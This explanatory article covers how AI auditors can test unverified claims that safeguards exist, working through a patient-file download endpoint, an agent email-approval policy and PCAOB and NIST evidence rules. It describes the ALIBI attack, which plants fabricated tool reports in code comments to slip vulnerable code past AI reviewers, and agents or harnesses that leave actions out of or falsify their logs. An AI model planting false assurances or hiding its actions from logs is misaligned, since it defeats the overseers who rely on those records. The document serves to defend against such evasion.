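# How AI auditors should weigh unverified claims that a safeguard already exists

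## What a safeguard claim is and who is asked to rely on it

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or detect harm, such as a login screen or a rule that two people must sign any large payment. Auditors call these measures "controls". A safeguard claim is a statement, in any document or message, that such a measure exists or works. People make these claims often, and mostly in good faith. Nobody who builds, buys or inspects a large system can check every part of it, so everyone relies on someone else's word for some parts.

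AI auditors increasingly have to decide whether to accept someone's word that a safeguard exists. An AI auditor is an AI system asked to judge whether code, an organisation or another AI system meets a requirement. It might be a language model that reads a proposed change to a program, or one that compares a company's access lists with its rules. The claims usually reach it as text, mixed in with the material it is judging. The practical problem is how much a claim the auditor has not checked should affect its verdict.

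### The forms a claim takes

According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such claims appear in system documentation, procurement answers and incident reports. In software work, they also appear beside the code. The examples here are invented, but most will be familiar to anyone who has worked in a company.

| Form | Usual writer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code comment | The programmer | "The caller has already checked that this user may read the file." |
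| Architecture note | The team that designed the system | "The API gateway verifies the user and the clinic before any request arrives." |
| Written policy | Management | "Managers must remove a leaver's access within one working day." |
| Questionnaire answer | A supplier's sales or security staff | "Yes, a person approves every external email that our agent sends." |
| Tool report | A program that analyses code | "A length check precedes this copy on every path." |
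| Certificate | An outside assessor | "The company's access controls met the standard on the date of assessment." |

These lines commit their writers to different things. The policy says what managers must do, but a company can have the policy even if no manager follows it. The certificate covers one scope and one date, and the system under review may fall outside both. A tool report looks least like a claim because a program produced it, but such programs sometimes miss real safeguards or report ones that don't exist. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) presents an analyser for C and C++ code that lists, for each sensitive operation, the guards that hold on every path to it. The paper also tests AI auditors with notes about guards that did not exist, and describes an earlier attack, ALIBI, which puts fabricated tool reports inside code comments to get vulnerable code past AI detectors.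 Even the form of a claim can therefore mislead an auditor about who wrote it. Auditing standards rank sources by reliability, but an auditor has to know the real source to use the ranking.

### Design, implementation and operation

"We have a safeguard" can mean three separate things: that the safeguard would work as described (design), that someone has put it in place (implementation), or that it has worked throughout the period that matters (operation).

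A safeguard can fail because of its design alone, even if it is installed everywhere and staff use it every time. For example, a firm whose AI agent can email documents might require a person to approve each email with an attachment before it leaves the firm. If the approval screen shows the text of the email but not the recipient's address, a confidential file can still go to a stranger, because the person approving it has no way to notice.

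If the screen is given the address and the attachment, its design is sound. But the firm might add it only to the agent's chat window and forget the overnight jobs, which send mail by another route. The implementation would then be at fault, because half the emails would never go through the screen, even though it worked correctly every day.

A safeguard can also fail in operation even when it is well designed and fully installed. Suppose a software update switches off the approval step for one week in March before someone notices and switches it back on. An auditor who reads the settings in April will find the safeguard properly installed and learn nothing about the emails sent that week. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that only the record of a run shows what an agent did, while its configuration shows what it could do.

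A claim rarely makes clear which of the three questions it answers. The questionnaire answer in the table ("approves every external email") sounds like a statement about operation, but its writer may have looked only at the product's design.

### What AI auditors do in late 2026

AI auditors are most common in code review. A programmer who wants to change a shared code base opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it is added. GitHub is the largest platform for this work. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's own AI reviewer, Copilot, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the platform by March 2026, and that more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Copilot explores the surrounding repository and reads linked issues and pull requests, which gives it more evidence than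 the changed lines alone would but also exposes it to more claims.

AI systems also write much of the code under review. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents drafted more than 40% of the platform's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the real share may be higher. An agent that drafts a function can also draft the comment claiming that the function has a safeguard, in which case the comment adds no second opinion.

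Teams differ in how much weight they give the AI's verdict. In many, it is advice to a human reviewer. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, would go further and let an agent approve or block most changes, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code. He argues partly that people who review agents' code tend to approve it with little scrutiny anyway, but he concedes that a language model may silently approve a change when an unsure human would typically speak up. Some evidence suggests that people are commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source repositories for AI research and development, where by June 2026 the rate of comments on AI-assisted pull requests had dropped to 36% of its level in early 2024. The rate had dropped to 46% on pull requests without detected AI use, so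 AI authorship can explain only part of the fall.

Testing company controls is an older trade, and AI has made less progress in it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed by the US Congress in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires public companies to document and test their internal financial controls every year. A tester might take a sample of payments and check each one for a second signature. In KPMG's *The 2025 SOX Survey* (2025), companies reported that testing whether a single control works took an average of 16 hours, up from 12 in the 2022 fiscal year. Software firms want to sell companies tools that reduce this work, but few companies use AI for it yet. *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that only 4% of companies Deloitte surveyed in May 2026 used AI to test these controls, while 58% planned to.

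Other surveys give higher numbers. *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Gartner, a research firm, asked 743 people in internal audit about their use of AI, and 30% used it for audit testing. This is compatible with Deloitte's result, because Deloitte asked about one legally required programme, while Gartner's respondents described their own work on audits of every kind, and only 15% of auditors in Gartner's research said that their department routinely ran formal AI use cases. So far, AI in this field mostly helps people decide what to test. In KPMG's *Revolutionizing internal controls* (2026), which polled about 3,900 audit and risk leaders in April 2026, 33% named research, planning and risk assessment as their main use of AI in controls work, against 8% for analysing a control's design and 6% for testing whether it operates effectively.

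The newest setting is the review of AI agents' records. An agent that sends emails or moves files leaves a log, and someone has to compare that log with what its operator has promised. Zhao and colleagues work through a constructed example with three records: the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail server that every outgoing message must pass through. In it, an email goes to a press address on 6 March 2026. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the permissions server has no matching approval. A reviewer with only the agent's log would probably have called the email approved.

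Nobody seems to have counted how often organisations give this job to an AI. The nearest figure is for reviews of code written by agents. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents in data running to April 2026, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). They treat the count as a lower bound. In most of those cases (208,145), the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Agents' logs will become more plentiful because the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, with duties that start in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

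### Two ways to be wrong

An AI auditor can rely on a safeguard that is absent or report that a safeguard is missing when it is present. Liu and Gao study the false statements that correspond to these errors. A false assurance is a false statement that a safeguard is present, and a false alarm is a false statement that one is missing. Either can come from a tool, a document or a person, and the auditor can repeat it in its own finding. Liu and Gao found that models yield to false assurances more readily than to false alarms.

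Wrongly accepting a safeguard claim and wrongly rejecting one harm different people. When an auditor relies on a safeguard that doesn't exist, the people it should have protected are harmed, often months later and with no trace in the review. When an auditor reports an existing safeguard as missing, the developers immediately face delays and pointless work, and they stop listening to the auditor. Liu and Gao cite false positives as a main reason why developers abandon tools that analyse code.

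This difference in timing affects which mistakes the makers of AI reviewers learn about. GitHub judges Copilot's reviews partly by developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down on its comments, and partly by whether developers fix the flagged issues before merging. A false alarm can get a thumbs-down within minutes, but a review that wrongly assumes a safeguard exists contains no comment about it for developers to rate. GitHub also tests the reviewer against known code issues, which can catch such misses if the test set includes safeguards that exist only in a document. Copilot leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews, and in those cases a developer cannot tell whether the reviewer found the relevant check, relied on a note saying it existed, or never considered it.

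### The download endpoint

In an invented case, a service holds patient records for several clinics. A developer proposes adding a file-download endpoint, an address from which a program can request files such as scans or referral letters. An AI reviewer must pass or reject the change.

The handler, the code that answers the request, reads a file identifier from the request, fetches that file from storage and returns it. It doesn't check permissions, so anyone whose request reaches it gets the file. But the repository also has an architecture note with this sentence: "The API gateway verifies the user and the clinic before any request arrives."

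An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API gateway is a separate server that receives outside requests before they reach the service. It can identify the caller, reject those without permission and forward the rest. A check in one place is easier to maintain than a copy in every handler, so a handler without its own check is normal behind a working gateway, but the code would look the same if somebody had forgotten the check.

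The reviewer cannot confirm the claim from the code, because the gateway is a different program. Its rules are in its own configuration, often in another team's repository or in a cloud provider's settings, and the handler could be identical if no gateway existed. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) lists "cross-repository context" among the tool's additions in November 2026, so some AI reviewers may be able to read a gateway's configuration file if it is stored in a repository. The reviewer in this case has only the service's own repository. Even with the configuration file, the reviewer would not know whether the running gateway uses that version, or whether requests can reach the service by a route that avoids the gateway.

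Some researchers would limit the reviewer to what it can see. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that tests whether each claim in a model's reasoning about a vulnerability rests on evidence in the code and the recorded reasoning, or on an outside assumption. A verdict of "safe, because the gateway checks permissions" would fail that test because the code doesn't support it, though the patients' files might still be protected.

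If the reviewer passes the change and the gateway does not do what the note describes, people at one clinic, or strangers, may be able to download another clinic's patient files. If it rejects the change and the gateway works, the clinics wait longer for a feature they need and the developers add a check they may not have needed. The reviewer cannot tell from the repository whether the gateway works as described.

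## Rewriting the claim so that it can be checked

In the download case, the reviewer has one sentence to go on: "The API gateway verifies the user and the clinic before any request arrives." Even if it could ask for any record, it would not know which one to choose, because the note does not specify what "verifies" means, which requests count as "any request" or which version of the gateway the writer meant. If a request later got through unchecked, the writer could answer that the note did not cover that kind of request. An auditor therefore has to start by rewriting the claim so that evidence could refute it.

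Rewriting a claim so that it can be checked takes interpretation, because the same words can call for different checks in different settings. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), a paper on translating written rules into formal logic, uses the example "all requests must be authenticated". For a service that takes card payments on an open network, a list of trusted network addresses cannot satisfy that rule, because some legitimate payments come from addresses on no list. The card industry's security standard also requires proof that the caller has permission for payments specifically.

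How an auditor interprets a claim affects what they find. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) tests AI-written code against SOC 2, a standard for protecting customers' data that states objectives and leaves the technical measures to each company, so the researchers had to write their own checklist. They first checked 16 pieces of code for four dangerous constructions and found none. After adding five more kinds to the list, they found that two of the 16 let anyone download files without logging in.

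### The four parts of an auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an AI agent auditable when its writer or the auditor has specified four things:

- the policy that the agent must follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which links what the records contain to a verdict

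An auditor can tell that "Our agent is safe" fails this test without opening a log. Before accepting a job, professional auditors ask whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the evidence, and the definition adapts those questions.

The auditor has to settle all four parts before reading any record. Otherwise, a firm whose agent emailed a journalist without approval could decide afterwards that a click in a chat window had counted as approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly advises anyone checking a human approval step to name the oversight it should provide, build a trace that could prove the claim false, and decide in advance what observation would establish control.

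### The three verdicts

An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the auditor can reach this verdict only if the record that should contain the missing item is complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if every recorded action met the policy and there is evidence that the records cover every action in scope. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

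Because the claim is about every action, contradicting it takes much less evidence than supporting it. One unapproved email refutes "a person approves every external email", but even thousands of approved emails don't establish it, because there may be an unapproved one that nobody recorded.

Zhao and colleagues prove this in a simple model. Call one possible history of the period, including its records, a world *w*. Let *R(w)* be the records the auditor reads in *w*. Suppose that *R(w₁)* = *R(w₂)*, but the claim is true in *w₁* and false in *w₂*. The auditor reads the same records in both worlds, so a fixed decision rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in *w₂* and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w₁*, which leaves only "undecidable". An auditor can therefore show that some evidence cannot support a claim by describing a world with the same evidence in which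 the claim is false.

The model assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never add ones that did not happen. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail server run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. An auditor who doubts either assumption would need more evidence, even to contradict a claim.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, shows that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however large the log is. For example, if a log lists every call to a database but omits the queries, an auditor can count the calls but can't tell from it whether the agent requested forbidden data.

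### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to an invented firm whose agent can read one folder of documents, summarise it and email files. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They rewrite this to say only that, in March 2026, each of the agent's external emails with attachments met version 3 of a policy called P-7.

P-7 requires each of these emails to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email leaves. To check this, the auditor needs the logs of the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway, which carries all outgoing email.

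Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the firm has set up an approval step and that the agent is allowed to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The unrestricted email permission is worth reporting. But the configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the claim about March is true.

With all three logs, the auditor can check whether an individual email met P-7. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the authorisation server recorded that a user had approved a grant for one recipient and one file. Three seconds later the agent logged an email that named this grant, and one second after that the gateway logged the delivery, with a hash that it had computed itself. The recipient and the hash match in all three records, so this email met P-7. The agent's log alone would have shown only that the agent named a grant.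 The server's log shows that a user approved it, and the gateway's log shows what left the firm. To verify the claim about March, the auditor still needs to find the same match for all the other deliveries that month.

The email of 6 March to a press address had a confirmation in the chat window but no grant in the authorisation server's log. The gateway's log shows that the email left the firm, so if the authorisation server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

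The confirmation doesn't count because the agent's own interface generated it. Draft rules from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) similarly forbid an agent to treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorisation, and require a link to a grant from the authorisation server. The server can ask the user directly, for instance through a notification on their phone, so the agent never handles the user's credentials. A grant still shows only that someone approved the email, and the auditor cannot tell from it what that person understood.

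For another email, the agent's log records no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains an approval, but the lost log may have contained one. The auditor therefore records the verdict on this email as undecidable rather than as a violation, and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In the last state, the agent's log has a valid signature and a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one so later edits can be detected. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the verdict is undecidable because P-7 covers only what the agent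 sent. The auditor could settle the question if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

### Why an agent's own log is not enough

A company's payments usually leave a second record, such as the bank's, but an agent's actions often don't. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents. In all of them, only the harness, the program that runs the model and calls its tools, wrote the record of what happened. Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can support a claim about such a system.

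Coverage requires evidence that would reveal any action missing from the agent's log, such as a record that the agent doesn't write. Without such evidence, the agent could send an unapproved email and leave it out of its log. The claim would then be false, but the auditor would see the same records as if it were true, so a verdict of "supported" isn't justified. With an independent record, the auditor can look for deliveries that the agent didn't log and for logged emails that the gateway never delivered.

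*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) expresses coverage as the ratio *C = M / N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have left a record and *M* is the number of those events with at least one validated observation. Brömme warns against taking *N* from the log under test, because events missing from the log would then be left out of both numbers. In the email case, coverage is 3/3 if *N* comes from the agent's log, but 3/4 if *N* comes from the gateway and the fourth email was the agent's.

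An action is authorised only if the approval covers the details that matter, such as the recipient and the file. If an independent record shows only that someone approved "send email", the auditor cannot rule out that the person approved a message to the firm's lawyer and the agent wrote to the press. The IETF draft's minimum log fields leave this gap because they include the action requested but not its recipient or other arguments. A person need not approve each email separately. Zhao and colleagues prefer one approval for a defined batch, because constant requests may lead people to click without reading. An auditor can still check each email against the approved batch.

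A log's completeness needs its own test. A signature or hash chain helps to show that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them, but it can't reveal an event that the harness never wrote down. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record of a coding agent called aider and made its harness falsify that record in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain verified every time. Gaps also occur without tampering. When they ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released, its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

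Reading a record more carefully doesn't reliably show whether someone altered it. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people did no better, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. On a new set of runs, Dai and colleagues compared the records with a separate log, kept by the test environment, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. This caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. But they controlled the whole environment, and a firm whose agent can act through unmonitored routes should expect worse results.

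All three conditions are necessary, but meeting them doesn't guarantee support. In the email case, the auditor would also need to know that no email can bypass the gateway.

### Six common claims

Zhao and colleagues apply the same approach to six claims that companies often make about their agents.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Run records whose identifiers for the model, its tools and its controls match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
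| We log every external action | A match in both directions between the agent's log and an independent record that every relevant action must reach | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | For each one, a grant that a user approved, valid at the time and covering its arguments | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
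| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hash chain that match keys and a checkpoint held by another party, plus a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | Whether tampering is impossible, and events that no second record covers |
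| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The versions of the agent and the test, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The claim about evaluations differs from the others because it rests on a score. Zhao and colleagues use their own benchmark to illustrate how a score can mislead. A set of rules for finding agents with more permissions than their tasks need got an overall F1 of 0.654 (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it), while flagging every agent got 0.601. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across six data sources, and on two of them flagging every agent did slightly better. On the source where the rules scored 0.961, a rule that looked only at the order of items in the configuration got a perfect score, so a high score there is weak evidence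 of skill at finding excessive permissions.

### The gateway note, rewritten

The word "verifies" is the hardest part of the gateway note to rewrite. It could mean that the gateway checks that the caller has a valid login and belongs to some clinic, or that it checks whether the caller's clinic owns the requested file. Only the second check would stop one clinic from downloading another's scans.

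Common practice makes the weaker reading quite likely. According to *Microservices security*, a guide for developers, most teams make coarse checks at the gateway and finer ones inside each service. Security Boulevard (2025), summarising guidelines from the US standards institute NIST, describes a pattern in which the gateway establishes who the caller is, while rules about what each caller may do sit closer to the individual services. If the clinics' system follows this pattern, the note could be true and the new endpoint would still expose patients' files, because the gateway's designers expected the handler to check what each caller may do.

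The claim also covers "any request", but a gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out about a gateway for AI agents' tools. If another server on the internal network can connect to the records service directly, the gateway's rules don't apply to that connection.

Some real documentation is precise on these points. The manual for *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that records what AI agents do, describes a table of routes, the addresses at which the system accepts requests, and states that the system denies any request to a route missing from the table. The manual gives the version that introduced this rule (0.107), explains what happened to anonymous requests before then, and names one type of connection that the table doesn't cover. It also describes a test that blocks the software build if developers have left a route out. These are all still claims,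 but a reviewer could check each one.

With invented details, the gateway note might become: "Since 9 November 2026, version 41 of the gateway's configuration has blocked every request to the records service unless the caller has a valid login and belongs to the clinic that owns the requested file. This rule will cover the new download route from the day the route is released. Requests can reach the service only through the gateway."

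| Question | Answer in the rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Which routes? | All routes of the records service, including the new download route |
| Which version? | Version 41 of the configuration running in production |
| Which check? | A valid login, and a match between the caller's clinic and the file's owner |
| Since when? | 9 November 2026 for existing routes; release day for the new one |
| Which records, and who writes them? | The running configuration (the gateway team), the network rules (the cloud provider) and the log of incoming requests (the records service) |
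| What would refute it? | A configuration that checks only the login; a test account that obtains another clinic's file; a network rule that allows direct connections; or a request in the service's log that never passed through the gateway |

Any one of those findings would contradict the claim. The first is probably the quickest to look for, because a gateway cannot compare clinics unless it can look up who owns a file. If the configuration contains no such lookup, the reviewer can conclude that the claim is wrong without checking any logs.

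In the email case, the gateway's log was the independent record, but here the gateway is the safeguard being tested. Its log cannot show which requests bypassed it, so the reviewer needs the service's log or the network's. The new route has had no traffic, so no log can show yet how the rule works there. Before release, the reviewer can check only the rule's design and whether someone has put it in place.

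The reviewer has only the service's repository, so it has to call the rewritten claim undecidable. But it can now name the missing records (the running configuration and the network rules) and ask the gateway team a question they may be able to answer in minutes: "Does version 41 check that the caller's clinic owns the file?"

### What the method leaves out

Zhao and colleagues set aside materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter to the people relying on the audit. Under their rules, one late approval for a lunch menu contradicts the March claim as much as a confidential file sent to a journalist does. The verdict is right in both cases, but a reader also needs to know how serious the exception was.

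These rules also leave out sampling, although auditors rarely check everything. Suppose that 1% of a very large set of emails lack approval. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. With a sample of 300, it falls to about 5%. A clean sample of 300 can justify a statement such as "probably fewer than 1% of emails lacked approval", but under these rules no sample can support "every email had approval". An AI auditor can often check every record, so the strict rule is more practical for it than for a human team. Neither sampling nor a full check will detect problems with emails that are missing from the list.

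Nobody has yet measured how well auditors do with the method, but Zhao and colleagues propose an experiment to find out. Researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and score the auditors' verdicts, including how often auditors wrongly declare a claim contradicted.

Some claims are too vague to rewrite without changing their meaning. Whether "the agent discloses no identifying information" is true depends on what readers could work out from a text, which an auditor can't determine from a log field. An auditor can have a program check part of the claim, such as "no outgoing email contains a patient number", but an agent could meet that condition and still describe a patient in enough detail for neighbours to recognise them.

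Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrite narrowed even the email claim. The firm's claim covered every external email, while P-7 covers only those with attachments. An agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without breaking P-7. If the auditor found the narrower claim supported, the firm would still have no evidence that a person had approved that message.

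## What audit standards accept as evidence that a safeguard works

Suppose the gateway team replies to the reviewer's question. One engineer writes that version 41 does check the clinic, a colleague attaches a configuration file, and a third person offers a day of logs. The reviewer must decide whether any of this is enough evidence. Financial auditors have detailed written rules for that decision because they judge company controls every year and a regulator inspects their work. For US public companies, that regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's *AS 1105* sets out what counts as audit evidence, and its *AS 2201* explains how to test controls over financial reporting.

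### Enough evidence, and good enough evidence

AS 1105 requires evidence to be both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on whether it is relevant to the point at issue and reliable. A genuine certificate for the clinics' payroll system is reliable but has no bearing on the gateway. An anonymous message about the gateway is relevant, but the auditor can't rely on it.

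Better evidence reduces the need for corroboration, but the PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Suppose five engineers tell the reviewer that the gateway checks clinics. If each learned this from the architecture note, they would give the same answer whether or not the check existed, so the reviewer still has only the note. This problem can also arise unintentionally in a repository, because a code comment, a setup guide and a questionnaire answer may all repeat one sentence. An AI auditor that treats each repetition as corroboration will become more confident without having any more evidence that the check exists.

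The relevance of audit evidence depends on whether a test addresses the control directly, when the auditor performs it and how detailed the information is. If a monthly report shows that the gateway refused 12,000 requests but doesn't separate expired logins from attempts to open another clinic's files, it doesn't help the auditor judge whether the clinic check works.

The amount of evidence an auditor needs also depends on risk. In AS 2201, this means the risk that the control doesn't work and the risk that a serious weakness would result if it doesn't. Recent changes, past errors, complexity and reliance on other controls can all raise this risk. The gateway protects patient files and its configuration is only weeks old, so the reviewer should ask for more evidence than it would for a limit on file name length. The PCAOB adds that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a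 control is failing than to conclude that it works.

### Which sources deserve more weight

AS 1105 gives some general rules about reliability:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else.
- Company information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.
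- Original documents are more reliable than copies or scans, whose reliability depends on how the company made and kept them.

These rules can conflict. An independent consultant who has only read the note knows no more than the reviewer, whereas the engineer who wrote version 41 knows what it does but isn't independent. If an outside party attaches restrictions or disclaimers to its evidence, auditors should also consider how these affect the evidence's reliability. A security firm's letter is weak evidence here if it includes a disclaimer that the firm didn't test file downloads.

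Most evidence about a company's safeguards comes from the company. Under paragraph .10 of AS 1105, auditors should test whether such information is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. They should also check that it is precise enough for their purpose. To test the gateway's log, the reviewer could send a few requests and see whether correct entries appear, then compare the total number of entries with the service's own count. The reviewer would also need to check that each entry records both the caller's clinic and the file's owner, because the claim depends on both.

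Paragraph .10A covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and then gave to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. The auditor should find out where it came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. They should then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that would prevent or reveal changes. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so companies that use the calendar year first come under it in their 2026 audit.

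Similarly, the gateway team might download the network rules from its cloud provider and send them to the reviewer as a spreadsheet. The rules come from an outside company, but anyone on the team could have deleted a row. A reviewer that can read the provider's settings directly avoids this problem.

In its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), the CAQ, a US body that represents audit firms, asked for a delay because it found the new paragraph too unclear to implement. The PCAOB kept the date but softened enforcement. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), an auditor may skip the separate test after concluding that there is at most a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. The auditor must base that conclusion on the risk, the importance of the information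 and the results of other work, including what the auditor learned about the information's source. An AI auditor that receives a spreadsheet with no history would have little basis for that conclusion.

Under paragraph .29, if two sources of evidence conflict or the auditor doubts one of them, the auditor should do whatever work is necessary to resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Suppose the note describes a clinic check but the configuration contains only a login check. The reviewer should find out whether the clinic check has moved elsewhere or never existed, rather than assume a compromise between the two documents or accept the more confidently worded one. If the note is wrong about this, the reviewer also has a reason to re-examine anything else it accepted based on the note alone.

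### From asking about a control to repeating it

AS 2201 ranks four ways to test a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and applies each one to an invented control in which a manager compares the list of open accounts with the list of people who have left the company every month.

| Test | What the auditor does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
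| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Asks the manager how she makes the comparison |
| Observation | Watches someone perform the control | Sits beside her while she does it once |
| Inspection | Examines records | Reads the lists she used and the account closures that followed |
| Reperformance | Carries out the control independently | Makes the comparison again and checks whether she missed anyone |

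Both PCAOB standards state that inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. The manager may describe the procedure perfectly because she has read it, even in a month when she skipped it. Observation shows that she can do the comparison, but it covers only the time the auditor is in the room, and people may work more carefully when watched.

Inquiry is still useful in combination with other tests. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish and questions staff at each important step, which can reveal a missing control that no document mentions. The PCAOB allows that inquiry alone might be enough to update an earlier test if there is little risk that the control has since stopped working. By analogy, a reviewer who tested version 41 in November might only need to ask in December whether anyone had changed it, because the November test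 would still provide most of the support.

Auditors usually test a control's design through a combination of inquiry, observation and inspection, and can add reperformance when testing its operation. Tests provide more evidence when they cover a longer period or are performed closer to the date on which management assesses its controls.

Missing paperwork doesn't prove that a control is missing, because some controls leave no documents and small companies often keep informal records. In those cases, AS 2201 lets auditors combine inquiry with observation, less formal documents or reperformance. An AI auditor needs the same flexibility, or it will raise false alarms about small teams whose safeguards work but are poorly documented.

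### Why a sign-off shows so little

Many controls are reviews, usually recorded as a signature, a ticked box or a click on "approve". AS 1105 mentions inspecting records for evidence of authorisation as one way to test a control. This works well if the control is the authorisation itself, such as a rule that a director must approve payments above a certain amount. But a review is useful only if the reviewer notices problems, and a signature isn't evidence that they do.

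Suppose the manager signs a list of 400 open accounts without changing anything. According to personnel records, three of the account holders had already left, so the review failed even though the signature is genuine. In another month, nobody on the list had left. The signed list is correct, but it would have been correct even if she hadn't read it. To find out whether she reviews the list properly, the auditor has to look at a month when the list included someone who had left.

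Under AS 2201, auditors determine whether a control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. If the control is a review of accounts, the reviewer's signature can help show authority because it identifies her. Evidence of her competence and of how the control operates would include the lists she compared, the rule she used to decide which accounts to question, and what happened to the ones she questioned. Reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the review, is stronger evidence because it can reveal what she missed.

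The same applies to code approvals. An approved pull request shows that someone with the right account clicked a button. Monperrus points out that people tend to approve agents' code with little scrutiny, which is a reason not to assume that the approver reviewed it carefully. If the human reviewer had asked why the download handler contained no permission check, that question would be better evidence of a careful review than the approval. An AI auditor could also review the change without seeing the earlier verdict, then compare its findings with the first reviewer's.

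### How NIST's methods compare

NIST's guide *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out procedures for assessing security at organisations outside the US government that hold sensitive government information. Assessors can examine documents, systems and activities. They can also interview people, or test a mechanism or activity by putting it under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.

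Interviewing corresponds to an auditor's inquiry, and examining is close to inspection. Testing is broader than reperformance, because an assessor can create conditions that the organisation's staff never tried. An auditor who reperforms the monthly account comparison repeats the manager's work, whereas a security tester might create an account for a made-up employee who has supposedly left and see whether anyone closes it.

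Unlike AS 2201, the guide doesn't rank the methods or set a minimum number of them. It lists options for each requirement, and the assessor chooses among them. To check limits on administrator accounts, for example, an assessor may examine items such as the access policy, a list of administrators, the system's settings and its audit records. The policy states what is supposed to happen, while the audit records may show what did happen, but an assessor can report either one as "examined". An AI auditor that uses NIST's terms should therefore also name what it examined.

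Assessors adjust how much work they do by varying its depth and coverage. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and coverage is the number and kinds of things the assessor examines. Notes on a related NIST guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, list basic, focused and comprehensive levels of depth. NIST describes basic coverage as a representative sample, chosen by type and by number within each type.

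Assessing the claim in the gateway note requires checking both what the rules do and whether every route has one. An assessor who read one route's rule line by line could learn what "verifies" means but miss an unprotected route. Confirming that every route has some rule could establish coverage of "any request" at the gateway, but the assessor might not notice that the rules check only logins.

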